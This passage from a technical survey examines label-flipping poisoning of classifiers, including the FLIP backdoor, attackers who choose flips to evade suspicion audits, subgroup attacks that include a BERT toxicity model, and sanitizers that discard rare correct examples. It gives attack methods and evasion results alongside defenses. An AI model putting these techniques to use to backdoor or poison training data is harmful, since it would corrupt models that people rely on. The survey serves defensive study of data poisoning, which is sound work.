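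In another example from Dey and Islam, trimming raised AUPRC on dog to cat but also raised attack success from 23.0% to 25.7%. This is weak evidence because attack success with the trimmed score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across three training runs, about as large as the increase.

### An attacker who knows the score

The adaptive attacker in this study can compute the defender's exact suspicion score. The attacker sets a limit on that score and picks the flips with the highest FLIP scores within it. Because each flip changes the suspicion scores of neighboring examples, the attacker repeats the selection three times.

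The prototype audit caught only 1.4% of the dog-to-cat flips chosen to evade it, while the neighbor score caught 58.5% of them. Those flips targeted the prototype score, so this result does not show that the neighbor score can resist an attacker who targets it. The number of flips that could pass each score is better evidence. With the same limit, the attacker could get 579 flips past the prototype score but only five past the neighbor score. Many dogs are almost as similar to the average cat as to the average dog, but few have mostly cats as neighbors.

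Dey and Islam tested whether the defender gains by using a score the attacker did not expect. They used each score to delete 5% of the data and retrained three times.

| Score the attacker evades | Attack success, neighbor audit | Attack success, prototype audit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Prototype | 22.2% | 24.2% |

Switching scores made no clear difference to attack success. Against flips that evade the prototype score, the neighbor audit caught 45.0% and the prototype audit 28.4%, but attack success differed by only two points, which could be chance with three runs. Dey and Islam conclude that catching more flips eventually stops helping. That may be true of flips chosen to evade an audit, but in the ordinary attack, better detectors on truck to deer reduced attack success from 51.3% to almost zero.

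The same experiment is more encouraging for the defender than they suggest. Deleting images lowered attack success by only four or five points, so the success rate was below about 30% even without a defense. FLIP had reached 94.7% with no limit on how suspicious its flips could look. The limit removed most of the attack's strength because flips that look ordinary do not teach the backdoor well. An attacker who evaded the prototype audit reached 24.2% attack success, about the same as the 24.3% for one who ignored the audit and lost most of the flips.

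That comparison could change with a stronger attacker, because this one kept the new labels FLIP had already assigned. An attacker who searched for both effectiveness and low suspicion might find flips that have both.

### Counting the flips that would look ordinary

Dey and Islam tried to predict where the audit would work before running an attack. For a pair such as dog to cat, they measured how suspicious each dog in the training set would look if it were labeled "cat". They counted the dogs with a neighbor score of 0.5 or less, meaning that at least ten of a dog's 20 neighbors were cats. The calculation needs only DINOv2 features and the correct labels, and takes seconds for all 90 pairs of classes.

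| Attack | Flips that would look ordinary | AUPRC, trimmed prototype | Attack success, no defense | Attack success after the prototype audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit removed the backdoor where the count was zero, but about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded in the other three cases. Detection got steadily worse as the count rose, yet attacks were no more successful at a count of 265 than at 72.

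A zero count also left the adaptive flipper with almost no labels to flip. On truck to deer, only eight trucks could be flipped with a neighbor score of 0.9 or less. Restricting the flipper to those trucks cut attack success from 99.9% to 1.7%, and lowering the limit to 0.5 cut it to 0.2%.

The pattern is plausible but rests on very few cases. Dey and Islam tested only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90, that have a count of zero. The other three pairs they tested have some of the highest counts, so the results provide little evidence about the many pairs with a handful of ordinary-looking flips. Trucks and deer are also much easier to tell apart than cats and dogs, so the count may only measure how similar two classes are.

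The defender cannot compute the count exactly, because it requires correct labels. An attacker who works as an annotator could compute it and use it to pick a vulnerable pair. The count also underestimates the attacker's options, because nearby flipped labels make one another look ordinary.

### Limits of the evidence

All the retraining results come from one dataset, one network design, one flip budget and one trigger. Dey and Islam also tried a small patch in one corner of the image, but the attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time before any defense. Jha and colleagues had reached 99.9% with patches in all four corners. The one-corner attack was too weak to show much about defenses.

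CIFAR-10 is also an unusually favorable dataset for DINOv2, which learned from web images of similar objects. A simple neighbor vote on DINOv2's features reaches 96.3% accuracy, well above the 92.57% of the ResNet-32 that the defender is trying to protect. A defender with such good features might do better to build the classifier directly on them. The audit would be more valuable for medical scans or industrial images, where no public network represents the classes as well, but the neighborhoods and class averages may be much less informative there.

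Deletion was the only response the study tested. Dey and Islam suggest trying relabeling, lower weights or a more tolerant loss next.

A newer label-only attack gives some independent support for using pretrained features. Xu and colleagues train an image generator to find a natural variation within classes, often a shift in color. They flip the labels of the images that show this variation most strongly, then use the generator to add it to test images. With 1% of the labels outside the target class flipped, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Cleanlab, which implements confident learning, did not separate the flipped labels from correct ones. DivideMix left attack success at 100%, although it had lowered the success of a version of FLIP with an optimized trigger from 78.2% to 24.4%.

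On CIFAR-100, a defense that uses the pretrained network CLIP reduced the new attack's success rate from 96.7% to zero, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 68.6%. Another defense, which first learns features from the training images without their labels, reduced the attack's success rate to 1.3% but lowered accuracy to 62.1%. It could be useful where no suitable pretrained network exists. Neither test included an attacker who chose label flips to evade the defense.

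## Flips concentrated in one subgroup

An attacker who mislabels a natural group, such as spam that advertises a lottery, doesn't need a backdoor trigger, because the model then misclassifies ordinary new members of the group. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues designed such an attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) and tested it on images, film reviews and census records.

Their attacker never sees the victim's training data but has a separate sample of the same kind. The attack has three steps:

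1. Divide the sample into groups. If the data has annotations such as race, sex and education, each combination of values is a group. Otherwise, train a network on the sample and split its last-layer features into 100 clusters.
2. Choose a group to attack.
3. Take examples from that group, give them all the same wrong label, and add them to the victim's training data.

The attacker adds α mislabeled examples for each group member already in the training data. At α = 1, the group has as many wrong labels as correct ones.

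The table gives averages for the five clusters that lost the most accuracy in each test. Damage is the loss of accuracy on new members of the group, in percentage points. UTKFace is a set of face photographs that the network sorts by gender, and Adult is a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000.

| Data and network | Group size | Damage, α = 1 | Damage, α = 2 | Loss outside the group, α = 1 |
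|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 121 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 181 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, small | 48 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, large | 38 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, small | 171 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, large | 136 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| Adult | 45 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

On UTKFace, adding about 38 poisoned images to a training set of 7,000 lowered accuracy on one group by 38.5 points. Groups defined by annotations were usually harder to attack than clusters, but the harm to them was easier to interpret. In the Adult data, accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2.

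These figures describe the worst cases. Some groups have only a few dozen test examples, so choosing the five largest drops also favors groups whose drops were exaggerated by chance. The attacker also benefited from knowing the victim's type of network. When Jagielski and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, damage to the large model was only about 16 points.

### Flipping labels that already exist

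An attacker who can flip existing labels needs to corrupt fewer examples than one who can only add mislabeled ones. To make wrong labels twice as common as correct ones in a group of 120 correctly labeled examples, the attacker must add 240 examples or flip 80 labels. In general, adding αm mislabeled examples to a group of m produces the same ratio of wrong to correct labels as flipping αm/(1 + α) labels. Flipping can also remove every correct label in the group, which adding examples cannot. But added examples make the group larger (360 instead of 120), so they have more influence on a model that also has to fit the rest of the data. The damage in the table therefore doesn't carry over directly to flips.

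In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) flipped existing labels. One of their groups was the 314 harmless comments annotated as being about Buddhists in a training set of 269,037 internet comments. Flipping two-thirds of the group's labels to "toxic" changes about 209 labels, or 0.08% of the dataset. BERT Medium, a mid-sized language model, lost 82 percentage points of accuracy on such comments, while the much smaller BERT Tiny lost two.

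The group can also be a whole class. *Poisoned Acoustics* used microphone recordings from road junctions in Melbourne and flipped the labels of 48 trucks, about a quarter of the roughly 182 in the training set. The model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, with no visible change in overall accuracy.

The study is weak evidence about how few flips an attacker needs. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so if the clean network had classified nearly all of them correctly, overall accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points. Either the clean network already misclassified many trucks, or differences between the three training runs masked the drop in accuracy. The first explanation is plausible, since 84.4% of the recordings are cars and a network that labeled every recording "car" would score almost as well. The reported numbers also conflict, because the largest attack used 192 flips,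 more than the number of trucks in the training set.

### Which groups are most at risk

A model can fail on one group and not on others only if it can tell the group apart. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, express this as a weighted average:

> P(label | image) = Σ over groups a of P(label | image, a) × P(a | image)

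Suppose men and women are equally common in a set of scans, and an attacker relabels 60% of the women's positive scans as negative. If sex is obvious from the scan, a well-fitted model gives a sick woman a 40% chance of a positive label and classifies her scan as negative. If the scan doesn't reveal sex, the model averages the women's 40% with the men's 100%, gives every sick patient a 70% chance, and still classifies everyone correctly.

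Jones and colleagues tested this by relabeling a random 25% of the positive images in one patient group. They found no significant harm where a classifier trained to recognize the group had an AUROC below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy on the group fell more the easier the group was to recognize. Every case above 0.9 used chest X-rays and every case below it used skin or eye images, so other differences between the datasets could explain part of the result.

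The formula also shows why a small gap in error rates between groups can be misleading. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) removed demographic information from the features of CT scans, then flipped up to 100% of one sex's cancer labels. The gap between men and women stayed at or below 0.046, compared with nearly 1 for the original features. But if a model can't distinguish the sexes, the wrong labels affect its predictions for both. It could become useless for everyone and still show no gap, so the test also needed a measure of accuracy within the attacked group.

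Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for properties that predict how many added points an attacker needs. They attacked 2,736 groups in the Adult data, using linear support vector machines and points optimized for the purpose. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it was a good predictor. The best one was

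> lowest clean-data loss of any model found that misclassifies at least half the group − clean-data loss of the ordinary model

If this difference is small, the model can get the group wrong while still fitting the rest of the data, so correct labels elsewhere do little to prevent the attack. Groups with similar attributes can differ a lot in how easy they are to attack. Among women in clerical jobs, attacking those listed as "not in family" required adding points equal to 7% of the training set, compared with 2% for those listed as "unmarried".

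Gupta and colleagues found that subgroup size did matter for neural networks. Attacks on the smallest groups mostly failed, with average damage of four points on the comments and nine on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Attacks on the largest groups did heavy damage whatever the size of the model. For mid-sized groups, larger models were often much more vulnerable, as with the comments about Buddhists. But Rose and colleagues counted the poison needed to reach a fixed level of damage, while Gupta and colleagues flipped a fixed share of each group, and so many more labels in a large group.

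The evidence from medical images is mixed on whether smaller groups are more vulnerable to flipped labels. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) changed pneumonia labels to "no finding" in one age or sex group at a time. Patients aged 20 or under, 6% of the training set, were the most vulnerable age group in all three types of network tested. With 75% of their pneumonia labels flipped, the network missed significantly more of their cases, but its overall performance did not change significantly. Across groups, the link between size and vulnerability depended on how vulnerability was calculated. Two formulas strongly linked smaller size to greater vulnerability, while the one Kulkarni and colleagues preferred gave a weak link in the opposite direction.

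### The defenses tested

Jagielski and colleagues tried two defenses designed to protect overall accuracy. TRIM trains a model, drops the examples with the highest loss, and repeats. For neural networks, it is the same as another defense, ILTM. SEVER drops examples whose gradients are outliers. They gave both defenses an advantage by supplying the exact number of poisoned examples. The table shows the damage to four face groups at α = 2 with the small network.

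| Group | No defense | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM completely protected the first group but made the attack on the fourth slightly worse. The averages are better than Jagielski and colleagues suggest when they stress this inconsistency. TRIM reduced average damage from 33 points to 12, and SEVER to about 18. At α = 0.5, TRIM reduced it from 13 points to about two, and SEVER to about five. The small network trains only its last layer, so correct labels from other groups probably still influenced its predictions and gave many of the wrong labels a high loss. On film reviews at α = 2, TRIM didn't help the small model and reduced damage to the large one by only about 8%.

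TRIM can make things worse. In a synthetic example, Jagielski and colleagues added 30 mislabeled points to a group of 20 correctly labeled ones. The model learned the wrong label for the group, so the correctly labeled points had the highest loss and TRIM deleted them.

Two backdoor defenses from the previous section did worse. Activation clustering found all the poison in the face data but deleted 25.7% of the training set, and damage to the subgroup fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. Since none of the poison was left, the remaining damage probably came from the deletions. On film reviews, it found 44.7% of the poison and deleted 31.1% of the data, and damage fell from 50.6 to 47.7 points.

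The spectral signatures defense found 13.3% of the poison in the reviews while deleting 15% of the data, which is no better than deleting reviews at random. On the faces, it found 45% of the poison, but damage rose from 22.2 to 29.0 points.

None of these tests included relabeling, confident learning or an audit with pretrained features.

### Two explanations for the same data

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners cannot resist the attack. The proof concerns two-class problems and makes three assumptions:

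- The data consists of k groups that don't overlap, and the learner knows which group each input belongs to.
- The learner gives one answer for the whole group, based only on the labels in that group.
- It chooses the answer that makes the fewest training errors, which is the group's majority label.

If n training examples are divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k members. An attacker who adds that many examples with the opposite label creates a tie, and one more decides the group's label. The published proof does not account for the tie. If the groups are unequal, the attack can need far fewer examples. With 1,000 examples, five groups and a smallest group that makes up 1% of the population, about 20 added examples are enough with 99.3% probability, compared with the 200 that n/k gives. Gupta and colleagues extended the argument to flips, where changing more than half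 the labels in any group decides its prediction. The same majority calculation applies to nearest-neighbor relabeling.

Real networks fit these assumptions only partly. No group in Jagielski and colleagues' tests fell to 0% accuracy, even with twice as many wrong labels as correct ones. Gupta and colleagues found the smallest groups the hardest to poison, although the theorem implies they should be the easiest. A network can sometimes use what it learned from other groups to classify a group's members correctly despite the wrong labels.

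As with the fully relabeled lottery emails, no learner or sanitizer can tell from the data alone whether a group's consistent label is false or just unusual. Suppose a dataset labels animal photographs as "fish" or "mammal", and every dolphin is correctly labeled "mammal" even though dolphins look like fish. If an attacker relabels every tuna as "mammal", the tuna will also look like fish and consistently have the label "mammal". A rule that changes the tuna's labels because they look like fish would change the dolphins' labels too.

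Suppose a rule changes the labels of such a group with probability q. The rule is right with probability q if an attacker flipped the labels and 1 − q if they were already correct, so its probability of being right can't exceed 1/2 in both cases.

The argument is weaker when the attacker can flip only part of the group. If the correct labels in a group are all the same, and the defender knows the attacker can flip fewer than half of them, the majority label must be correct. If the attacker can flip half or more, either label could be the original one.

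*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves a related limit for an attacker who can replace a random share of the examples. In some problems, this attacker can force any learner to treat two groups unequally without reducing accuracy, however much data the learner has. The unavoidable gap is inversely proportional to the rarer group's share of the data. This attacker is stronger than a label flipper, so the result doesn't show how much harm flips alone can do.

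### Information that can settle the question

A trusted set that includes the attacked group can distinguish between the two explanations, but a small random sample often misses a small group. A random sample of 100 faces from UTKFace's 7,000 training images would miss a 40-image group entirely about 56% of the time. A defender could instead cluster the images and check one or more from each cluster, which covers small groups with about the same amount of checking. The clusters should come from features that the suspect labels did not influence, and an attacked group may still be hidden inside a larger cluster. Jagielski and colleagues also suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, but they note that the defender must know which groups to include.

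The same applies to checking accuracy group by group. A table of results for each class would expose the truck attack if the test labels are correct. Kulkarni and colleagues flipped labels in both the training and validation sets. A defender who checked the model against those validation labels would count many missed cases of pneumonia as correct.

New annotators who are independent of the original ones can provide the missing labels. If an attacker has flipped half the labels in a large group, rechecking five random members finds at least one wrong label about 97% of the time. One careful check is enough to find a wrong label if the whole group has been flipped.

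Records of who supplied each label could also help. If one account labeled nearly every tuna a mammal and other accounts labeled them fish, the defender has reason to recheck that account's labels. This comparison fails if the attacker labeled the whole group or used many accounts.

*Poisoned Acoustics* proposes a digital signature over the complete set of labels and recordings, which the defender verifies before training. Changing any label after signing would make the check fail. However, the signature would not detect that an annotator had entered "car" for a truck before signing.

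## What is lost when correct but difficult examples are removed

A small group can also lose its correct labels without any attack, because a sanitizer mistakes them for flips. Suppose a training set has one photograph of a kiwi, correctly labeled "bird". The kiwi has no visible wings, so a model trained on the other photographs classifies it as a mammal, and the label "bird" has a high loss. Its nearest neighbors are mostly small mammals, whose labels differ from its own. Its self-influence is also high, because the model classifies it correctly only after training on that photograph. A hedgehog falsely labeled "bird" would look just as suspicious by all three measures. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, describes mislabeled examples and useful examples of rare types as statistically indistinguishable during training.

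### Why rare examples have to be memorized

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that to reach the best possible accuracy, a model often has to memorize examples whose labels it cannot work out from the rest of the data.

The argument treats each class as a mixture of many types, such as bird species seen from different angles. A few types are common, and a long tail of others are rare. A training set of n examples then contains many types exactly once. Some of these are so rare that the model will almost never meet them again, and memorizing them gains nothing. Others make up about 1/n of all data, and memorizing the one example can make the model right about the whole type. Nobody can tell from a single example how common its type is, so an accurate learner has to memorize them all. For correctly labeled data, Feldman proved that

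> expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of single examples the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a type that appears exactly once in the training set. Feldman's example has 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones of their type, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. A model that gets all 8,500 of these types wrong would have an error eight percentage points above the lowest achievable error, which is about 15%. Feldman gives the increase as about seven points with ten classes, probably because a model that guesses is right a tenth of the time.

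The argument extends to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its type and its label is more likely to be right than any other, the best policy is to trust that label, even though it will sometimes be wrong. When a type is common, the other examples reveal the correct label, and memorizing a wrong one can do harm. A sanitizer that deletes examples that are the only ones of their type probably loses as much accuracy as a learner that doesn't memorize them, since the final model is trained without their labels.

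The theory assumes that a model often cannot work out the label of a rare type of example from other types. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets, and that memorizing can hurt when many labels are wrong. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features.

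### Removing the memorized images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. They estimated each image's memorization score by comparing the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. The score was at least 0.3 for about 32% of the images.

Removing the images that a self-influence score would rank as most suspicious lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random 32%. These images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average ones, even though some of them were mislabeled. But the difference is less than a point, and both losses are small for a third of the data.

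The effect on individual test images was much larger. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images in which removing a memorized training image would lower a network's chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. In most pairs, the two images looked clearly alike. For 1,298 of the test images, only one training image had so large an effect, so if a sanitizer deletes it, no other can fully replace it.

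They also tried a method that needed less computation, which retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on all the images. It failed completely to find the memorized examples. Many influence scores also use only the last layer, though without retraining it, so they may be a poor guide to which examples a network has memorized.

### Detectors tested on known hard examples

Most datasets don't record which correct examples are hard, so it is difficult to count how many a detector destroys. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, built datasets in which they knew. They started with the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet and gave each class one of five levels of difficulty and one of five rates of random label errors, from 0% to 40%. They made classes difficult in three ways:

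- **Rarity:** each level had half as many images as the one before, so the hardest classes had a sixteenth as many as the easiest.
- **Variety:** the hard classes kept all their different images, while the easy ones had a few images and many rotated or flipped copies.
- **Closeness to the boundary:** they altered images to bring them nearer to another class, without changing the class that a strong pretrained model assigned.

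For each detector, the table gives the share of wrong labels it found, the share of the hardest correct examples it kept, and the accuracy of a network trained on the remaining data. AUM scores an example by taking the network's score for the given label, subtracting its highest score for any other label, and averaging the difference over training.

| Detector | Rarity: errors found | Rarity: hard examples kept | Rarity: accuracy | Boundary: errors found | Boundary: hard examples kept | Boundary: accuracy |
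|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, worse half dropped | 69% | 3% | 25.8% | 82% | 46% | 43.3% |
| AUM, worse half dropped | 86% | 0.1% | 23.9% | 99% | 51% | 47.7% |
| Loss mixture, as in DivideMix | 10% | 57% | 31.1% | 22% | 79% | 44.9% |
| Mixture of losses summed over training | 52% | 12% | 30.3% | 97% | 70% | 50.7% |
| Prediction error and distance to class average | 30% | 73% | 32.1% | 38% | 67% | 43.2% |
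| Forouzesh and Thiran's method | 46% | 61% | 34.9% | 68% | 77% | 49.8% |

When the hard examples came from rare classes, keeping them mattered more than finding errors. AUM found 86% of the wrong labels but led to the worst model. The detector that kept 73% of the hard examples found only 30% of the errors, yet its model was eight points better. The loss mixture did badly on both measures, dropping 43% of the hard examples and catching only 10% of the errors. When the hard examples were near the boundary, finding errors mattered more.

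The experiment makes these losses look larger than they might be in practice, because dropping half the data is harsh when only 20% of the labels are wrong, and because the test set had equal numbers of every class, so a rare class counted as much as a common one. Forouzesh and Thiran also don't give the accuracy of a network trained on the unfiltered data, so readers can compare the detectors with each other but can't tell whether any of them did better than no filtering.

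One study's method measures how far an image's features lie from the average for its labeled class when the network first fits half the labels. The study found that hard examples move toward their class during training, while mislabeled ones often stay away because they look different from the rest of the class. The method combines this distance with how often the network predicted the given label during training.

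An attacker could evade the distance test by flipping images that already resemble the wrong class. Nobody appears to have tried this against Forouzesh and Thiran's method, but Dey and Islam's prototype score, which also uses distances to class averages, caught only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it.

### Late Stopping

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, counted how many correct examples their own method wrongly removed. Co-teaching and similar methods begin with the examples that a network learns first. Late Stopping begins with all the data and removes the examples that the network learns last:

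1. Train a new network and record when each example first gets its given label for several passes in a row.
2. Stop once the network has learned all but a few percent of the examples, and drop the rest.
3. Repeat with another new network until the number of dropped examples matches the assumed error rate.

The next table shows what it cost to cut the share of wrong labels from 40% to 20%.

| Data and type of error | Correct examples before | Correct examples lost | Share lost |
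|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 27,228 | 89 | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, human | 29,896 | 283 | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, input-dependent | 27,094 | 384 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 27,341 | 304 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, input-dependent | 27,249 | 2,170 | 8.0% |

The losses are low except in the last row, where each class has only a tenth as many images as in CIFAR-10 and the label errors are concentrated in particular kinds of image. When the method ran to the end on that dataset, it removed about 12% of the correctly labeled examples and still kept about 3,000 mislabeled ones. Its final accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 45.7% for co-teaching and 43.7% for plain training.

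Ranking by loss found far fewer mislabeled examples in the same data. Of the 5,000 examples with the highest loss, 43% were mislabeled, compared with 92% of the 5,000 that the network learned last. A random choice would give 40%. The comparison probably favors Late Stopping, because that method trains for a long time and loss separates wrong labels best early in training.

Yuan and colleagues also looked at the mislabeled images their method kept. These mostly resembled common examples of the wrong class. On average, the network learned them 22,341st out of 45,000 under the false label and 28,452nd under the corrected label, so the false label was easier to learn. Yuan and colleagues say such examples are a problem for every method that selects examples. Here they arose from random label flips, but an attacker could look for them.

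### Cleaning data that needs no cleaning

A defender who sanitizes every dataset will often clean one that nobody attacked. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran several selectors on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, which contain few errors. Plain training reached 94.45% accuracy, while selecting examples with a loss mixture reached 92.85%, or 160 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

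Whether this loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the attack the defender fears. It would be worth accepting if the filter stopped a backdoor that works almost every time. But average accuracy doesn't show where the extra mistakes fall, and if the filter drops hard examples, those mistakes are probably concentrated in rare types of example.

### Rare classes and minority groups

Filtering can remove correct examples unevenly, as the rare classes in Forouzesh and Thiran's data show. The size of the dataset implies that the 40 hardest classes had about 25 images each, while the most common had about 400. Together, those 40 classes had roughly 800 correctly labeled images. Dropping the half of the data with the highest loss left about 24 of these, and filtering with AUM left about one. Most of the 40 classes must therefore have disappeared from the training set.

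Self-influence should have a similar bias, since a network has to memorize most examples from the tail. Feldman also suggests that the theory explains why methods that limit memorization, such as those that protect privacy, can reduce accuracy most for less frequent groups.

Correcting labels statistically has the same weakness. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, extended Feldman's model to wrong labels and studied three ways to train on them without deleting anything. One of these, loss correction, uses known error rates to undo the average effect of the errors. If each of two classes loses a share e of its labels to the other, and a share s of a type's labels are correct, training on the corrected loss amounts to training on the share

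> corrected share = ((1 − e) × s − e × (1 − s)) / (1 − 2e)

When e = 0.3 and a type has five examples, three correct labels give an s of 0.6, which the correction raises to 0.75. Two correct labels give an s of 0.4, which the correction lowers to 0.25. The method pushes the model further toward the majority label, so it backfires when most of a type's labels are wrong. With random errors at this rate, that happens 30% of the time for a type with one example, 16% with five, and about 2% with 25.

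Liu proved that, in general, the correction very probably helps frequent types of example and has a substantial chance of harming rare ones. Each rare type has little effect on overall accuracy, so the harm is easy to miss. Liu warns that this is especially worrying when the rare examples come from a historically disadvantaged group. Label smoothing, which mixes every label with a small equal share of all the classes, is safer for rare types because it never strengthens a wrong majority label.

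These probabilities apply only if errors are random. An attacker who targets a type with five examples needs to flip only three labels for the correction to always make the labels worse.

### Deleting and relabeling the same suspects

Suppose a rare type has five examples and a sanitizer flags three of them. All three labels may be correct, or an attacker may have flipped exactly those three to another class.

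| Response | If all five labels were correct | If the attacker flipped the three suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 correct, 0 wrong | 2 correct, 3 wrong |
| Delete the suspects | 2 correct, 0 wrong | 2 correct, 0 wrong |
| Relabel the suspects | 2 correct, 3 wrong | 5 correct, 0 wrong |

Deletion leaves the same data whether the sanitizer is right or wrong. The model loses some evidence about the type, but the two remaining labels are correct and may be enough to learn from. Relabeling is the best response if the sanitizer is right, but if it is wrong, relabeling leaves the type with a majority of wrong labels, as if the attacker had flipped three labels and the defender had done nothing.

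With two classes, relabeling corrects more labels than it spoils only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. In Forouzesh and Thiran's test with rare classes, only one of the seven detectors met that condition, with a precision of 59%. The others ranged from 14% to 44%. For the detectors that dropped nearly all the correct examples in the rare classes, precision within those classes was probably even lower.

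Deletion and relabeling differ less in their effects if the sanitizer flags all five examples. After deletion, the final model will probably assign the type to the class it most resembles, which is usually the class a relabeling rule would choose. Relabeling does more damage than deletion when some correct labels remain but the new labels outnumber them.

A third response is to keep the suspected examples but give them less weight. Suppose a rare type has five examples, the sanitizer suspects three of them, and each suspect counts half as much as a normal example. If all three suspects are correctly labeled, the correct labels have a total weight of 3.5. If all three were flipped, the two correct labels still outweigh them by 2 to 1.5. This seems a sensible compromise for rare types.

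### Confidence tracking

Pan and colleagues try to rescue hard examples by following how a network's predictions change. A network may give a difficult dog photograph a low probability of being a dog, but that probability usually rises faster than the probability of any other class. If the photograph shows a cat with the false label "dog", the probability of "cat" usually rises faster at first. After each pass t, the method records the gap between the given label and every other class c:

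> gap_c(t) = P(given label) − P(class c)

It then applies the Mann–Kendall test, which looks for a trend by comparing every pair of passes, adding one if the later gap is larger and subtracting one if it is smaller. If the gap grows on each of six passes, all 15 pairs count as increases, and the standardized score is 2.63. The method requires a score above 2.33 for every gap, so this gap qualifies even if the given label is still less likely than another class. The defender trains on the examples that pass and those that an ordinary selector chose.

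Adding confidence tracking to a loss mixture raised the share of correct labels kept on CIFAR-100 from 69% to 82%, averaged over four kinds of error. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.8% when 40% of the labels had been changed to a similar class. On clean CIFAR-10, confidence tracking recovered 0.64 of the 1.6 percentage points of accuracy lost to filtering. It improved some stronger selectors much less, and slightly lowered the accuracy of one of them in three of the four tests with random errors.

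Pan and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker, but its design suggests that an isolated flip should still fail the test, while a false label shared by a group of similar images could pass. They note that networks quickly fit consistent human errors, whose effects on training reinforce one another. The method also only adds examples to those the ordinary selector has chosen, so in any one round it can let more flips through but cannot remove any that the selector kept.

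Adding confidence tracking could therefore give an attacker more flips to choose from. Against a loss filter alone, the attacker needs flips that the network fits early. With tracking, flips that still have a high loss can also survive if the network's confidence in the false label keeps rising.

### Learned weighting

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, give each example a weight instead of choosing which ones to keep. The weight depends on s, the probability of the given label, and m, the probability of the most likely class:

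> weight = σ(αs − m) + σ(m − βs) + exp(−(δs − m)² / 2)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The three terms are meant to respond mainly to easy, hard and intermediate examples. After every training step, the method adjusts α, β and δ to lower the weighted loss on a batch of validation data, which may contain wrong labels.

LiLAW raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.2% to 76.6% when half the labels were replaced at random. With no added errors, accuracy stayed at 80.8%, so the method avoided the accuracy loss that filtering caused on clean CIFAR-10. The gains were larger on some medical images. On TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 52.2% with half the labels wrong, but fell by 1.3 points with no added errors.

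LiLAW gives the same weight to any two examples with the same s and m, so it cannot tell a hard example from one with a flipped label when those values match. For example, with α = 4, δ = 3 and β = 2, any example with s = 0.1 and m = 0.8 gets a weight of 1.93, while an easy one with s = m = 0.95 gets 1.39. When Moturu and colleagues used the separate terms to search for wrong labels, the term for hard examples also gave high scores to difficult images with correct labels.

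The proof that the weights carry information about wrong labels assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the class. Confident learning makes the same assumption, and an attacker who flips the labels of one type of image breaks it. If the validation data comes from the same suspect source, it will contain some of the flipped labels too. A few dozen flips would barely change three numbers shared by the whole dataset, but the flipped examples would keep a positive weight because the formula never gives a weight of zero. None of the main experiments included an attacker.

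### How many flips a gentler rule lets through

Any rule that keeps examples because they are slow to learn will also keep flipped examples that the network learns in the same way. No study of these remedies has measured how much an attacker gains from this, but results on random errors allow a rough estimate. In the test with rare classes, Forouzesh and Thiran's method kept 61% of the hard examples and missed 54% of the wrong labels. If it missed the same share of a 1,500-flip attack, 810 flips would remain. FLIP, the label-only backdoor, needed 500 flips to succeed 87% of the time. This estimate mixes datasets and treats all flips as equally easy to find, and an attacker who knew the rule would presumably get more flips through.

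### Checking the labels again

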